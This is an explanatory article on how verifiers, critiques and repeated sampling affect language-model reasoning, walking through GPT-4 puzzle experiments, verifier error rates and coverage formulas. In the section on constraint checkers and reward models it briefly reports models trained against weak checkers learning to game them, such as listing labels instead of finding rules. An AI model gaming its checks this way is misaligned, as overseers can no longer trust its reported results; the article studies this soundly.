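# Verifier Quality and Richer Feedback in Language Model Reasoning

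## What do verifiers, critiques and repeated sampling do?

A large language model writes an answer by sampling one fragment of text at a time from a probability distribution, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another. A family of methods builds on this by spending extra computation while the model answers, called test-time compute, without changing its training. The model makes several attempts, a verifier checks them, and in some versions a critique of a failed attempt goes into the prompt for the next one.

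Papers use different names for the parts. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses reasoner, verifier and refiner. The plainest name for the model that proposes answers is the generator. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed answer, such as a ten-line program or a second language model. A critique is text describing what is wrong with an answer. One model can fill every role, or a different system can fill each one. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a setup for research mathematics in which one agent drafts a proof in ordinary language and a second checks it and returns comments for revision. A separate system then translates the result into a formal language that a computer can check step by step.

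### One puzzle, three loops

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) tested language models on the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 by combining four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts only 4! × 4³ = 1,536 ways to order the numbers and choose the operators between them, ignoring parentheses, so an ordinary program can solve any instance by brute force. This makes the game a good test case, because whether an answer is right is not open to dispute.

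*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) casts doubt on whether the content of feedback matters at all when the verifier is never wrong. In the example whose prompts the paper prints, GPT-4 has to make 24 from the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6 (one solution is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1), and a program checks the arithmetic.

In the simplest loop, GPT-4 receives the instructions and the four numbers and replies. If the program rejects the reply, GPT-4 receives the same prompt again, without any earlier replies. The loop repeats until the program accepts a reply or GPT-4 reaches the limit of 15 or 25 attempts. This is called repeated sampling, or blind resampling when it is the control for a feedback method.

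The next version, binary feedback, keeps the failed attempt in the prompt and adds a statement that the answer is incorrect, followed by a request to try again.

The most detailed feedback also explains why an answer is wrong. After GPT-4 offered (6 − 1) × (4 − 1), it was told that the expression evaluates to 15 instead of 24. Its next two attempts evaluated to 18 and 17. In the run that Stechly and colleagues print, GPT-4 succeeded after seven rounds of feedback.

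Self-repair means showing a model its failed attempt and asking for a corrected one, with or without a reason for the failure. Moving from blind resampling to binary feedback adds both the verdict and the failed answer to the prompt, and the failed answer may itself do some harm. Comparing blind resampling with a retry that includes a full critique therefore can't, on its own, show the effect of the critique.

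Another reply from the same run gave 6 / (1 / 4), which equals 24 but uses only three of the four numbers. The program rejected it, but a program that tested only the value would have accepted it. A different reply opened with a remark about division by zero and then gave (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, which is a correct solution. The program rejected that too, as malformed, presumably because it could not parse the prose around the expression. A sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer, can still reject right answers.

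### Right, informative, usable

The quality of feedback depends on at least three things: whether the verdict is right, how much information the feedback adds to the verdict, and whether the generator can use it. Stechly and colleagues similarly distinguish verification, critique generation and what they call critique consideration, and their experiments show that a system can easily do well at one of these and badly at another.

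A bare "not correct" from a sound verifier is reliable but gives almost no information about the error. Feedback can also be detailed but unreliable. When GPT-4 criticised graph colourings (assignments of colours to points in which no two linked points should share a colour), it produced long, specific complaints, many of them about links that did not exist. It also contradicted itself when checking expressions that do equal 24. It calculated the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but labelled only 79.1% correct, so it marked some answers wrong even after calculating them correctly.

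Usability is the hardest of the three to judge from the feedback alone. "Evaluates to 15 instead of 24" is true and specific, but it gives little hint about which expression would work, since one that comes to 23 may be no closer in structure to a solution than one that comes to 15. An error message that names the faulty line of a program probably gives a better hint. Only an experiment can show whether a given generator can use either message.

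### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Two numbers describe how often a verdict is right. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. When Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4 itself as the verifier for Game of 24, it accepted 10.4% of wrong answers and rejected 20.7% of right ones. Rounded off and applied to 100 answers of which 20 are right, that gives:

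| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The true positive rate is 16/20, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 8/80, or 10%. The verifier gets 88 of 100 verdicts right, but 8 of the 24 answers it accepts, a third, are wrong. That share also depends on how often the generator is right. If only 5 of the 100 answers had been right, the same verifier would have accepted 4 right answers and 9 or 10 wrong ones.

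### Which verifiers deserve trust

As a rough starting guess, proof checkers are the most reliable verifiers, followed by constraint checkers, unit tests, reward models, and language models acting as judges. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on its type.

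A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Trust in the result depends on one small program, the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that kernel bugs were rare for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. That July, the kernel accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check. An older version of an independent checker had also accepted the false proof, because of a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now includes four additional kernels, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency.

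The bigger weakness lies outside the kernel. A proof checker can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the error. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are worse, because the proof goes through and the error can go unnoticed.

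Such slips are not rare. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and their circulating variants, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed. A model of the world can be wrong in the same way. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested a Python checker and a Lean-based one on proofs about games. Both rejected every invalid proof, but neither caught errors that the researchers had planted in the rules. This is why the check of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 covered the statement and the proof separately. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the statement experts had already vetted,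 and several independent checkers went through the proof.

Constraint checkers, such as the Game of 24 program, test an answer against a list of conditions, so they miss any error the list doesn't cover. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark whose checker looked only at the labels a model predicted, not the rule that should have produced them. After training against that checker, models began listing labels instead of finding rules, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A similar type of checker compares the final answer with an answer key. On mathematics it almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it accepts only 86 to 93% of right ones on average, rejecting the rest mostly because of notation and formatting. It also can't check answers to problems that nobody has solved yet.

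Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones, so they miss errors that appear only on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi's review includes a result in which measured success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by as much as 19 to 29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. Tests can also reject correct programs. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) notes that they are sensitive to superficial variations in code, and in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

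A reward model is a network trained on examples to score answers, either on the outcome as a whole or on each step of the reasoning. It doesn't run the answer or test it against explicit rules, and it can give high scores to reasoning that only looks good. In one experiment in the same review, a generator trained against a step-by-step reward model lost 43% of its gain in score when researchers rephrased its answers. Other reward models are strict. One accepted only 2% of wrong answers but also rejected 39% of right ones.

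The last type of verifier is a language model used as a judge. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges also favour answers for their position, length or authorship (a judge tends to prefer its own). Some judges will even approve a reply that consists of a single colon. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports high variation between prompts when models judge proofs. In Game of 24, GPT-4's false positive rate fell from 10.4% to 0.2% when Stechly and colleagues had it reason step by step before its verdict. An error rate for "GPT-4 as a judge" therefore means little without the prompt and the task. The advantage of judges is that they work where nobody knows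 how to write a checking program, and they can supply a critique along with the verdict.

### Coverage, and picking the answer

Suppose a generator solves one particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent because each is a fresh draw from the same prompt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is right, which researchers call coverage or pass@k (with k for the number of attempts), is therefore

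coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, coverage is 54% after 15 attempts, 72% after 25 and above 99% after 100. Each attempt adds less than the one before. After N attempts, the next adds p(1 − p)^N, which here is 5 percentage points for the first attempt and about 1.4 for the twenty-sixth. If p is zero, coverage stays at zero however many attempts are made. The formula applies to a single problem, and average coverage over a mix of easy and hard problems follows a different curve.

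It also doesn't hold for self-repair, where the prompt changes after every failure and the chance of success changes with it. Feedback is worthwhile in self-repair if it raises the next attempt's chance of success above p, the chance for a fresh draw, by enough to justify the extra text. If every retry includes the full history of failures, the total number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) grows with the square of the number of rounds.

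Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled answer is correct, but a system must still choose one to submit. Verified success is the probability that the answer a verifier selects for submission is correct. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, verified success equals coverage. Otherwise it is usually lower.

The usual way to choose an answer with an imperfect verifier is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers, scoring them all and submitting the one with the highest score. This can work well even when the scorer is a language model. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), it raised accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 71.5% to 90.0%. Majority voting (also called self-consistency) uses no verifier and submits the most common answer. It works when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If 2 of 15 attempts give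 the right number and 5 agree on a wrong one, voting submits the wrong one, although a sound verifier could have found the right one. Voting also works less well on Game of 24 than on problems with one short answer, because correct Game of 24 solutions can be written in many ways, which can split the vote.

Extra compute or engineering time can go to another attempt, a better check or a fuller critique. Another attempt takes the least compute or effort, but it adds almost nothing once p(1 − p)^N is small, and with a lenient verifier it is also another chance to accept a wrong answer. A better check makes better use of the attempts already made, but can't find a right answer that isn't among them. A fuller critique might raise p itself, which the other two can't do, provided that the critique is correct and the generator can use it.

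## If the verifier is never wrong, does the content of its feedback matter?

The cleanest way to test a critique is to keep every verdict correct and vary only how much information the generator gets about its mistake. Stechly and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle. They concluded that GPT-4 gained mostly from many guesses and a sound verifier, and much less from the information in the feedback. Their results support this for graph colouring and a disguised version of a block-stacking puzzle, but are inconclusive for Game of 24. On the plain version of the block-stacking puzzle, however, detailed feedback raised the success rate from 60% to 87%.

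### The tasks and their checkers

The experiments used GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023, and 100 problems per task. Stechly and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can solve them by being told only that its answer is wrong. With four options, a model that never repeats an answer finds the right one after at most three rejections.

The Game of 24 problems are those ranked 901 to 1,000 on a website that orders problems by how long people take to solve them. *Tree of Thoughts* used the same hundred. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, evaluates each expression.

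In graph colouring, GPT-4 receives a list of links between numbered points and the number of colours it may use, which is the smallest that works for that graph. The checker tests each link and rejects the colouring if any two linked points share a colour.

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange them. The model writes the whole sequence of moves in advance. Every move has preconditions. For example, to pick up a block, the hand must be empty and nothing can be on top of the block. A program called VAL checks the plan and rejects it if a precondition fails or the final arrangement is wrong.

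Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names changed. "Pick up" becomes "attack", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block on another block "craves" it. The prompt still states all the rules. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary planning software solves both versions in about a tenth of a second. GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems on the first attempt and 4% of the renamed ones.

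### Eight conditions

The baseline is a single answer. In self-critique, GPT-4 answers, judges its own answer in a separate query, and writes a critique if it finds fault. The loop ends when GPT-4 accepts an answer or after 15 rounds.

In three conditions, the checking program judges the answers and provides the feedback. Binary feedback gives only whether an answer is correct. First-error feedback also identifies one mistake: a badly coloured link, an impossible move with its unmet precondition, or the value of the expression. All-errors feedback lists every mistake, and isn't used for Game of 24, which is too simple to need it. In all three conditions, the prompt includes every earlier attempt and the feedback on it.

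The other three conditions are blind resampling with 15 tries, the same with 25, and a majority vote over 15 answers. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Binary feedback | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| First-error feedback | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
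| All-errors feedback | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 resamples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 resamples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote of 15 | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Voting and resampling both draw 15 answers, but resampling solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems and voting only 6%. In graph colouring, resampling solved 40% and voting 14%. GPT-4 often had a right answer among the 15 that the checker found and voting did not.

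### Why self-critique failed

Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's verdicts separately, on answers whose correctness they knew:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 71.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% |

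The last column overstates how well GPT-4 judges answers. Of the 500 colourings in the test, 382 were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time, more often than GPT-4 was. In Mystery Blocksworld, rejecting everything would have been right 79.4% of the time, almost exactly GPT-4's figure.

Rejecting 95.8% of correct colourings does serious harm in a loop, because GPT-4 discards a right answer and goes on to a wrong one. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier study of 100 graphs, had found the same problem. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs and recognised none of them as correct. In 39 cases it reported conflicts that didn't exist. In the remaining case the correct colouring came in the last round, so it counted as the final answer.

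Self-critique did help in Blocksworld, where GPT-4's judgement was mediocre but not hopeless. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) reported the same rise from 40% to 55% in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* and noted that some of it may come simply from the extra attempts. They also found that GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 wrong plans (84%) among its final answers. That is far above the 18.6% in the table, probably because the loop stops at the first plan GPT-4 accepts, so it has accepted nearly every final plan.

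A better prompt can recover some of the lost accuracy. When GPT-4 had to reason step by step before its verdict, it rejected only 4.3% of correct answers in Game of 24, and the self-critique score rose from 3% to 32%, not far below the 38% with the program. GPT-4 also wrote 17 times as much text while judging. On the other three tasks, the final scores stayed low or hardly moved (0% in graph colouring, 53% in Blocksworld, 5% in Mystery Blocksworld).

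Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found similar results on tasks other than puzzles. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, models struggled to correct their reasoning without an outside signal marking errors, and revision sometimes made their answers worse.

### Which gaps are bigger than chance?

With 100 problems per task, small differences in the main table mean little. A success rate p measured on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.9 percentage points for a rate of 60% and 3.4 for 87%. The standard error of the difference between those two rates is √(4.9² + 3.4²), or about 5.9 points. A gap of less than two standard errors could easily be luck.

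| Task | First error minus binary (points) | First error minus 15 resamples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | +2 (standard error 6.8) | +10 (6.6) |
| Graph colouring | −1 (6.8) | −3 (6.9) |
| Blocksworld | +27 (5.9) | +19 (5.8) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | −2 (4.0) | −1 (3.9) |

(This treats the conditions as separate samples. If they all used the same problems, as seems likely, the real noise is probably somewhat smaller.)

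Only Blocksworld meets the threshold, and it does so easily, with first-error feedback scoring 4.5 standard errors above binary feedback and 3.3 above resampling. Ten resamples beyond the first 15 raise the score only from 68% to 72%. If both methods were tested on the same problems, first-error feedback must have solved at least 19 of the 32 that 15 resamples failed to solve. So the feedback probably led GPT-4 to solutions that resampling rarely reaches, rather than just to the same solutions sooner.

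The small differences elsewhere are weaker evidence than they look. In graph colouring, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 13. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved so few problems that the benefit of a useful critique could easily have gone unnoticed. The 10-point lead over 15 resamples in Game of 24 might be real, although 25 resamples did at least as well.

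Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into sampling, may also confound the comparison with binary feedback. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt. The group's 2023 studies ran their feedback loops at 0. If the later study kept that setting, GPT-4 may have varied its answers too little after a bare "wrong", and some of the benefit of a detailed message could come from getting it to vary them more. The 19-point lead over resampling is harder to explain this way, because resampling ran at temperature 1, as it would be pointless otherwise.

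### From "doesn't matter" to "not as much"

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, covered Game of 24, graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues wrote in its abstract that "the content of critique doesn't matter to the performance of the system". The version published at ICLR in 2025 adds results for plain Blocksworld and replaces that claim with a weaker one, that the information in critiques has less effect than earlier literature had claimed. Stechly and colleagues left in a sentence describing the three levels of feedback as making very little difference, which no longer fits because those levels scored 60%, 87% and 83% on Blocksworld.

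Both abstracts also state that re-prompting with a sound verifier keeps "most of the benefits" of more elaborate methods. In Blocksworld, first-error feedback added 47 points to the single-answer score, and 15 resamples added 28, or 60% as much. "Most" is accurate, but the missing 40% is a large loss on a task where the feedback takes almost no effort to produce.

The group had seen a hint of this in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems with binary feedback and 43 with either kind of detailed feedback. The 12-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it was reasonable not to make much of it. GPT-4 also needed fewer rounds on average with first-error feedback (4.2) than with binary feedback (5.4).

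### Why blocks and not colours?

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, GPT-4 changed the offending colours 94% of the time when the program named one bad link in its colouring. The researchers then had the program report a correctly coloured link as an error, and GPT-4 changed those colours 94% of the time as well.

These repairs were local. Recolouring one point removes a conflict with one neighbour but can easily create a conflict with another, so a model can follow every instruction and get no closer to a solution. In the same study, GPT-4 also wrote critiques itself, many of them false. The researchers counted a problem as solved if a correct colouring appeared at any point, as if a sound verifier had stopped the loop there. GPT-4 scored 40% this way, about the same as with true critiques, bare rejections or 15 fresh samples.

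A Blocksworld message may be easier to act on. If a move fails because the hand is already holding a block, the obvious repair is to put that block down first, which often leaves the rest of the plan intact. "Evaluates to 15 instead of 24" doesn't point to a similar repair. The experiment didn't test this explanation, so it is a guess, but Mystery Blocksworld offers some support. In that version, VAL gives logically identical information in strange words (an action fails because "pain" is not true of an object), and GPT-4 gained nothing measurable from it. GPT-4 may have been unable to use the message, or too weak at the disguised task for any message to help.

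### The price of carrying the history

Stechly and colleagues have a second argument for resampling, which is that it's cheaper. Suppose the original prompt has b tokens and each failed attempt, with its feedback, adds h more. The prompt in round i then has b + (i − 1)h tokens, and over R rounds the model reads

Rb + hR(R − 1)/2

tokens. Blind resampling reads only Rb. If b and h are both 100 and all 15 rounds are necessary, the feedback loop reads 12,000 tokens and resampling reads 1,500. The difference would pay for another 105 readings of the original prompt.

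This overstates the money saved. The model also has to write an answer in every round with either method, and according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, providers usually charge about five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. Most loops also end early. In graph colouring, even a small saving favours resampling, since the feedback brought no improvement. In Blocksworld, 25 resamples still fell 15 points short of first-error feedback, and the slow rise from 68% to 72% suggests that catching up would take many more, if it is possible at all.

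More samples helped in Game of 24. The *Tree of Thoughts* method, which has the model build and judge partial solutions in a search tree, had a reported success rate of 74%. Stechly and colleagues estimated that it cost about as much as 150 ordinary queries with step-by-step reasoning. In their tests, GPT-4 solved 70% of the puzzles when given 150 tries at the plain prompt, with the program checking each one.

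### A generator surrounded by critics

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) recommend an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. "Hard" critics, such as VAL, a simulator or a set of unit tests, check correctness. "Soft" critics, which may themselves be language models, judge matters such as style. A controller merges their comments into the next prompt, or changes the prompt to push the model towards a different kind of plan. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic approves.

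The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the hard critics, and it covers only what they check. Whether the system finds a plan depends on the generator. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, Kambhampati and colleagues report success rates of 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. In Mystery Blocksworld the rate was about 10%, because the language model rarely proposed anything close to a working plan.

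Critics in this scheme can give a bare "try again", name one error, list them all or suggest part of a better plan. The group's own experiments suggest that the extra detail sometimes doesn't help. This doesn't undermine the proposal, which also works with bare verdicts, but the use of detailed critics has to be justified for each task.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that anyone who can write a formal checker for a planning problem could often run an ordinary planner instead, and that a planner is far more efficient where it applies. They intend LLM-Modulo for problems that no single solver can express, such as a travel itinerary with a budget, fixed dates and a wish for variety. On one benchmark of such itineraries, adding critics raised the success rate to about six times the baseline within 10 rounds.

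### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, had beaten most of the older GPT-4-0613's scores by the autumn of 2024. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems in a single attempt, more than GPT-4 did with 15 rounds of the best feedback. o1-preview also solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. The smaller o1-mini solved 96% of 220 colouring problems from the earlier study's published code.

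To find problems that still needed a loop, Valmeekam, Stechly and their co-authors turned to harder sets, including Blocksworld with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 moves, larger graphs, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. They ran o1-preview in a loop with sound verifiers and feedback. They didn't run a resampling control, but the coverage formula, with the single-answer score as p, gives an upper limit on what resampling could have achieved. It is an upper limit because real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers average coverage.

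| Task (o1-preview) | Single answer | Loop with verifier | Rounds | Ceiling for that many fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% |
| Hard graph colouring | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trip planning | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

On hard Blocksworld the loop beat the ceiling by 13 points, or by 10 if the seven rounds came on top of the first answer. Since o1-preview's successes were mostly on the shorter plans, real resampling would probably have fallen well below 85%. Something in the prompt must have helped, whether the error messages or just the record of failed plans. Without a binary-feedback condition there is no way to tell which. The Sokoban and graph colouring results are compatible with pure luck over many draws. For travel planning, the loop only matched the ceiling,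 but o1-mini went from 1.7% to 41% in 10 rounds, where fresh draws at that rate would have reached at most 16%. (The 1.7% is 3 problems out of 180, so that limit is rough.)

Self-critique has improved as well. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The model solved 49.8% with a single answer. Up to 10 rounds of self-critique, with each verdict decided by a majority vote of five, raised this to 89.3%. Replacing the model's verdicts with VAL's raised it only slightly further, to 91.5%. On their disguised Blocksworld, self-critique raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%, as high as with VAL.

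Much of this came from telling the model exactly how to check a plan by looking up each move's preconditions, seeing whether they hold, and writing down the resulting state. On a set of puzzles with up to seven blocks, self-critique with these instructions reached 79.5%. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when Bohnet and colleagues removed the puzzle's rules from the prompt, and to 64.0% when they also removed the numbered checking steps. With only a general request to verify the plan by reasoning, it was 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for a first answer. These results show that the model's verdicts had become nearly as useful as a program's. But the researchers did not test feedback that gave only the verdict, or sampling new answers from scratch, so they can't show that the text of the critiques helped.

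Other recent experiments vary the feedback, but in different settings. *interwhen* (2026) inserted a verifier's messages into a Qwen3 model's reasoning, which raised the probability the model gave to the right answer by 32.6 points on mazes and 7.9 on spatial maps. The questions had four options, though, so a bare "wrong" would have helped too. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) found that specific messages from a checker only occasionally rescued a nearly correct Blocksworld plan. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) used the feedback to train Llama-3 rather than to prompt a retry. Detailed messages beat binary ones by 5 points in Blocksworld and by 15 in the disguised version, where GPT-4 had gained nothing.

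The most recent comparison comes from *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), in which language models plan for computer-controlled physical systems and receive feedback when a plan is unworkable. With informative feedback, GPT-5 succeeded 87.9% of the time, Qwen3.7-Plus 81.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 76.4%. All three succeeded less often when they received simpler messages at the same points in the process.

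## How often does a correct answer turn up when a model tries many times?

In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's success rate on Game of 24 rose from 5% with a single answer to 70% with 150 tries per puzzle. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their main measure was coverage, meaning the share of problems solved by at least one attempt.

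### Ten thousand attempts

Brown and colleagues used five sets of problems. GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and MATH (harder competition problems) have answer keys, and an attempt counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. In MiniF2F-MATH, the model writes formal proofs, which Lean checks. CodeContests (programming competition problems) and SWE-bench Lite (real faults in software projects) use tests to check the answers. An attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a whole session of reading and editing files, so the researchers stopped at 250 attempts per problem on that set.

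Coverage kept rising with more attempts in almost every case. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

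The smallest models' gains call for more caution. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, but some of those successes are probably lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers and grading checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but that model is much better and the problems are easier. On CodeContests, where a guess has little chance of passing the tests, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts.

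On a chart with a logarithmic axis for the number of attempts, coverage often rises in a nearly straight line, so that each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points. Brown and colleagues fitted the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants for a given model and task. This is close to a power law in the failure rate, because −log(coverage) is nearly equal to 1 − coverage once coverage is high. The fit is good for most combinations of model and task, but poor for some, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean problems.

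To estimate coverage at k attempts, they drew N samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k samples would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The results for each problem were then averaged. Averaging the success rates before applying the coverage formula gives a very different answer.

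### Why the average success rate misleads

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves one of them half the time and the other never, so its average success rate is 25%. In ten attempts at each, the model will almost certainly solve the first problem at least once but never the second, so its coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, is about 50%. Putting the 25% average into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10 overestimates coverage at 94%.

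Problems in real benchmarks vary in difficulty. The beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, is a convenient way to describe the model's success rates across them. With parameters α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the mean success rate is again 25%, but the rate is below 5% on about 28% of the problems and below 1% on about 13%.

The share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n over this distribution. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the exact value as B(α, β + n)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For whole numbers of attempts this is a simple product:

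β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

For ten attempts in the example, that is

1.5/2 × 2.5/3 × 3.5/4 × … × 10.5/11 ≈ 0.336

so coverage is about 66%. Each factor is the failure rate of the next attempt on the problems that remain unsolved. It starts at 75%, reaches 83% on the second attempt and 95% on the tenth, because the easy problems drop out and leave the hard ones behind.

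| Attempts | Every problem at 25% | Beta(0.5, 1.5), mean 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | 66% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 96% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The formula with the average rate gives an upper limit on coverage. This is because (1 − p)^n is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over problems is at least as large as its value at the average p. Bay and Yearick show that a wider spread of difficulty can only lower true coverage.

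All of this can happen without one attempt at a problem influencing another. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of a small Llama model on MATH-500 and found a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts in the same run after accounting for each problem's difficulty. It is reasonable to treat attempts at a single problem as independent, but not attempts pooled across a whole benchmark, because the problems differ in difficulty.

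### Where the power law comes from

On any one problem, the failure rate (1 − p)^k shrinks exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law. Brown and colleagues saw slower curves when they averaged over many problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to a small fraction of problems on which the model's success rate is extremely low.

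A problem with success rate p takes about 1/p attempts to solve, so after k attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with p below about 1/k. In the Beta(0.5, 1.5) example, about 1.27/√k of all problems have a success rate that low, and the exact failure rate approaches 1.13/√k. Halving the failure rate therefore takes four times as many attempts. If every problem had a 25% success rate, two or three more attempts would halve it.

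The same argument works for other distributions. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. For small p, (1 − p)^k is nearly e^(−kp), so for large k

failure rate ≈ ∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only supplies a constant. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reaches this result with a short change of variable. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density has this shape near zero.

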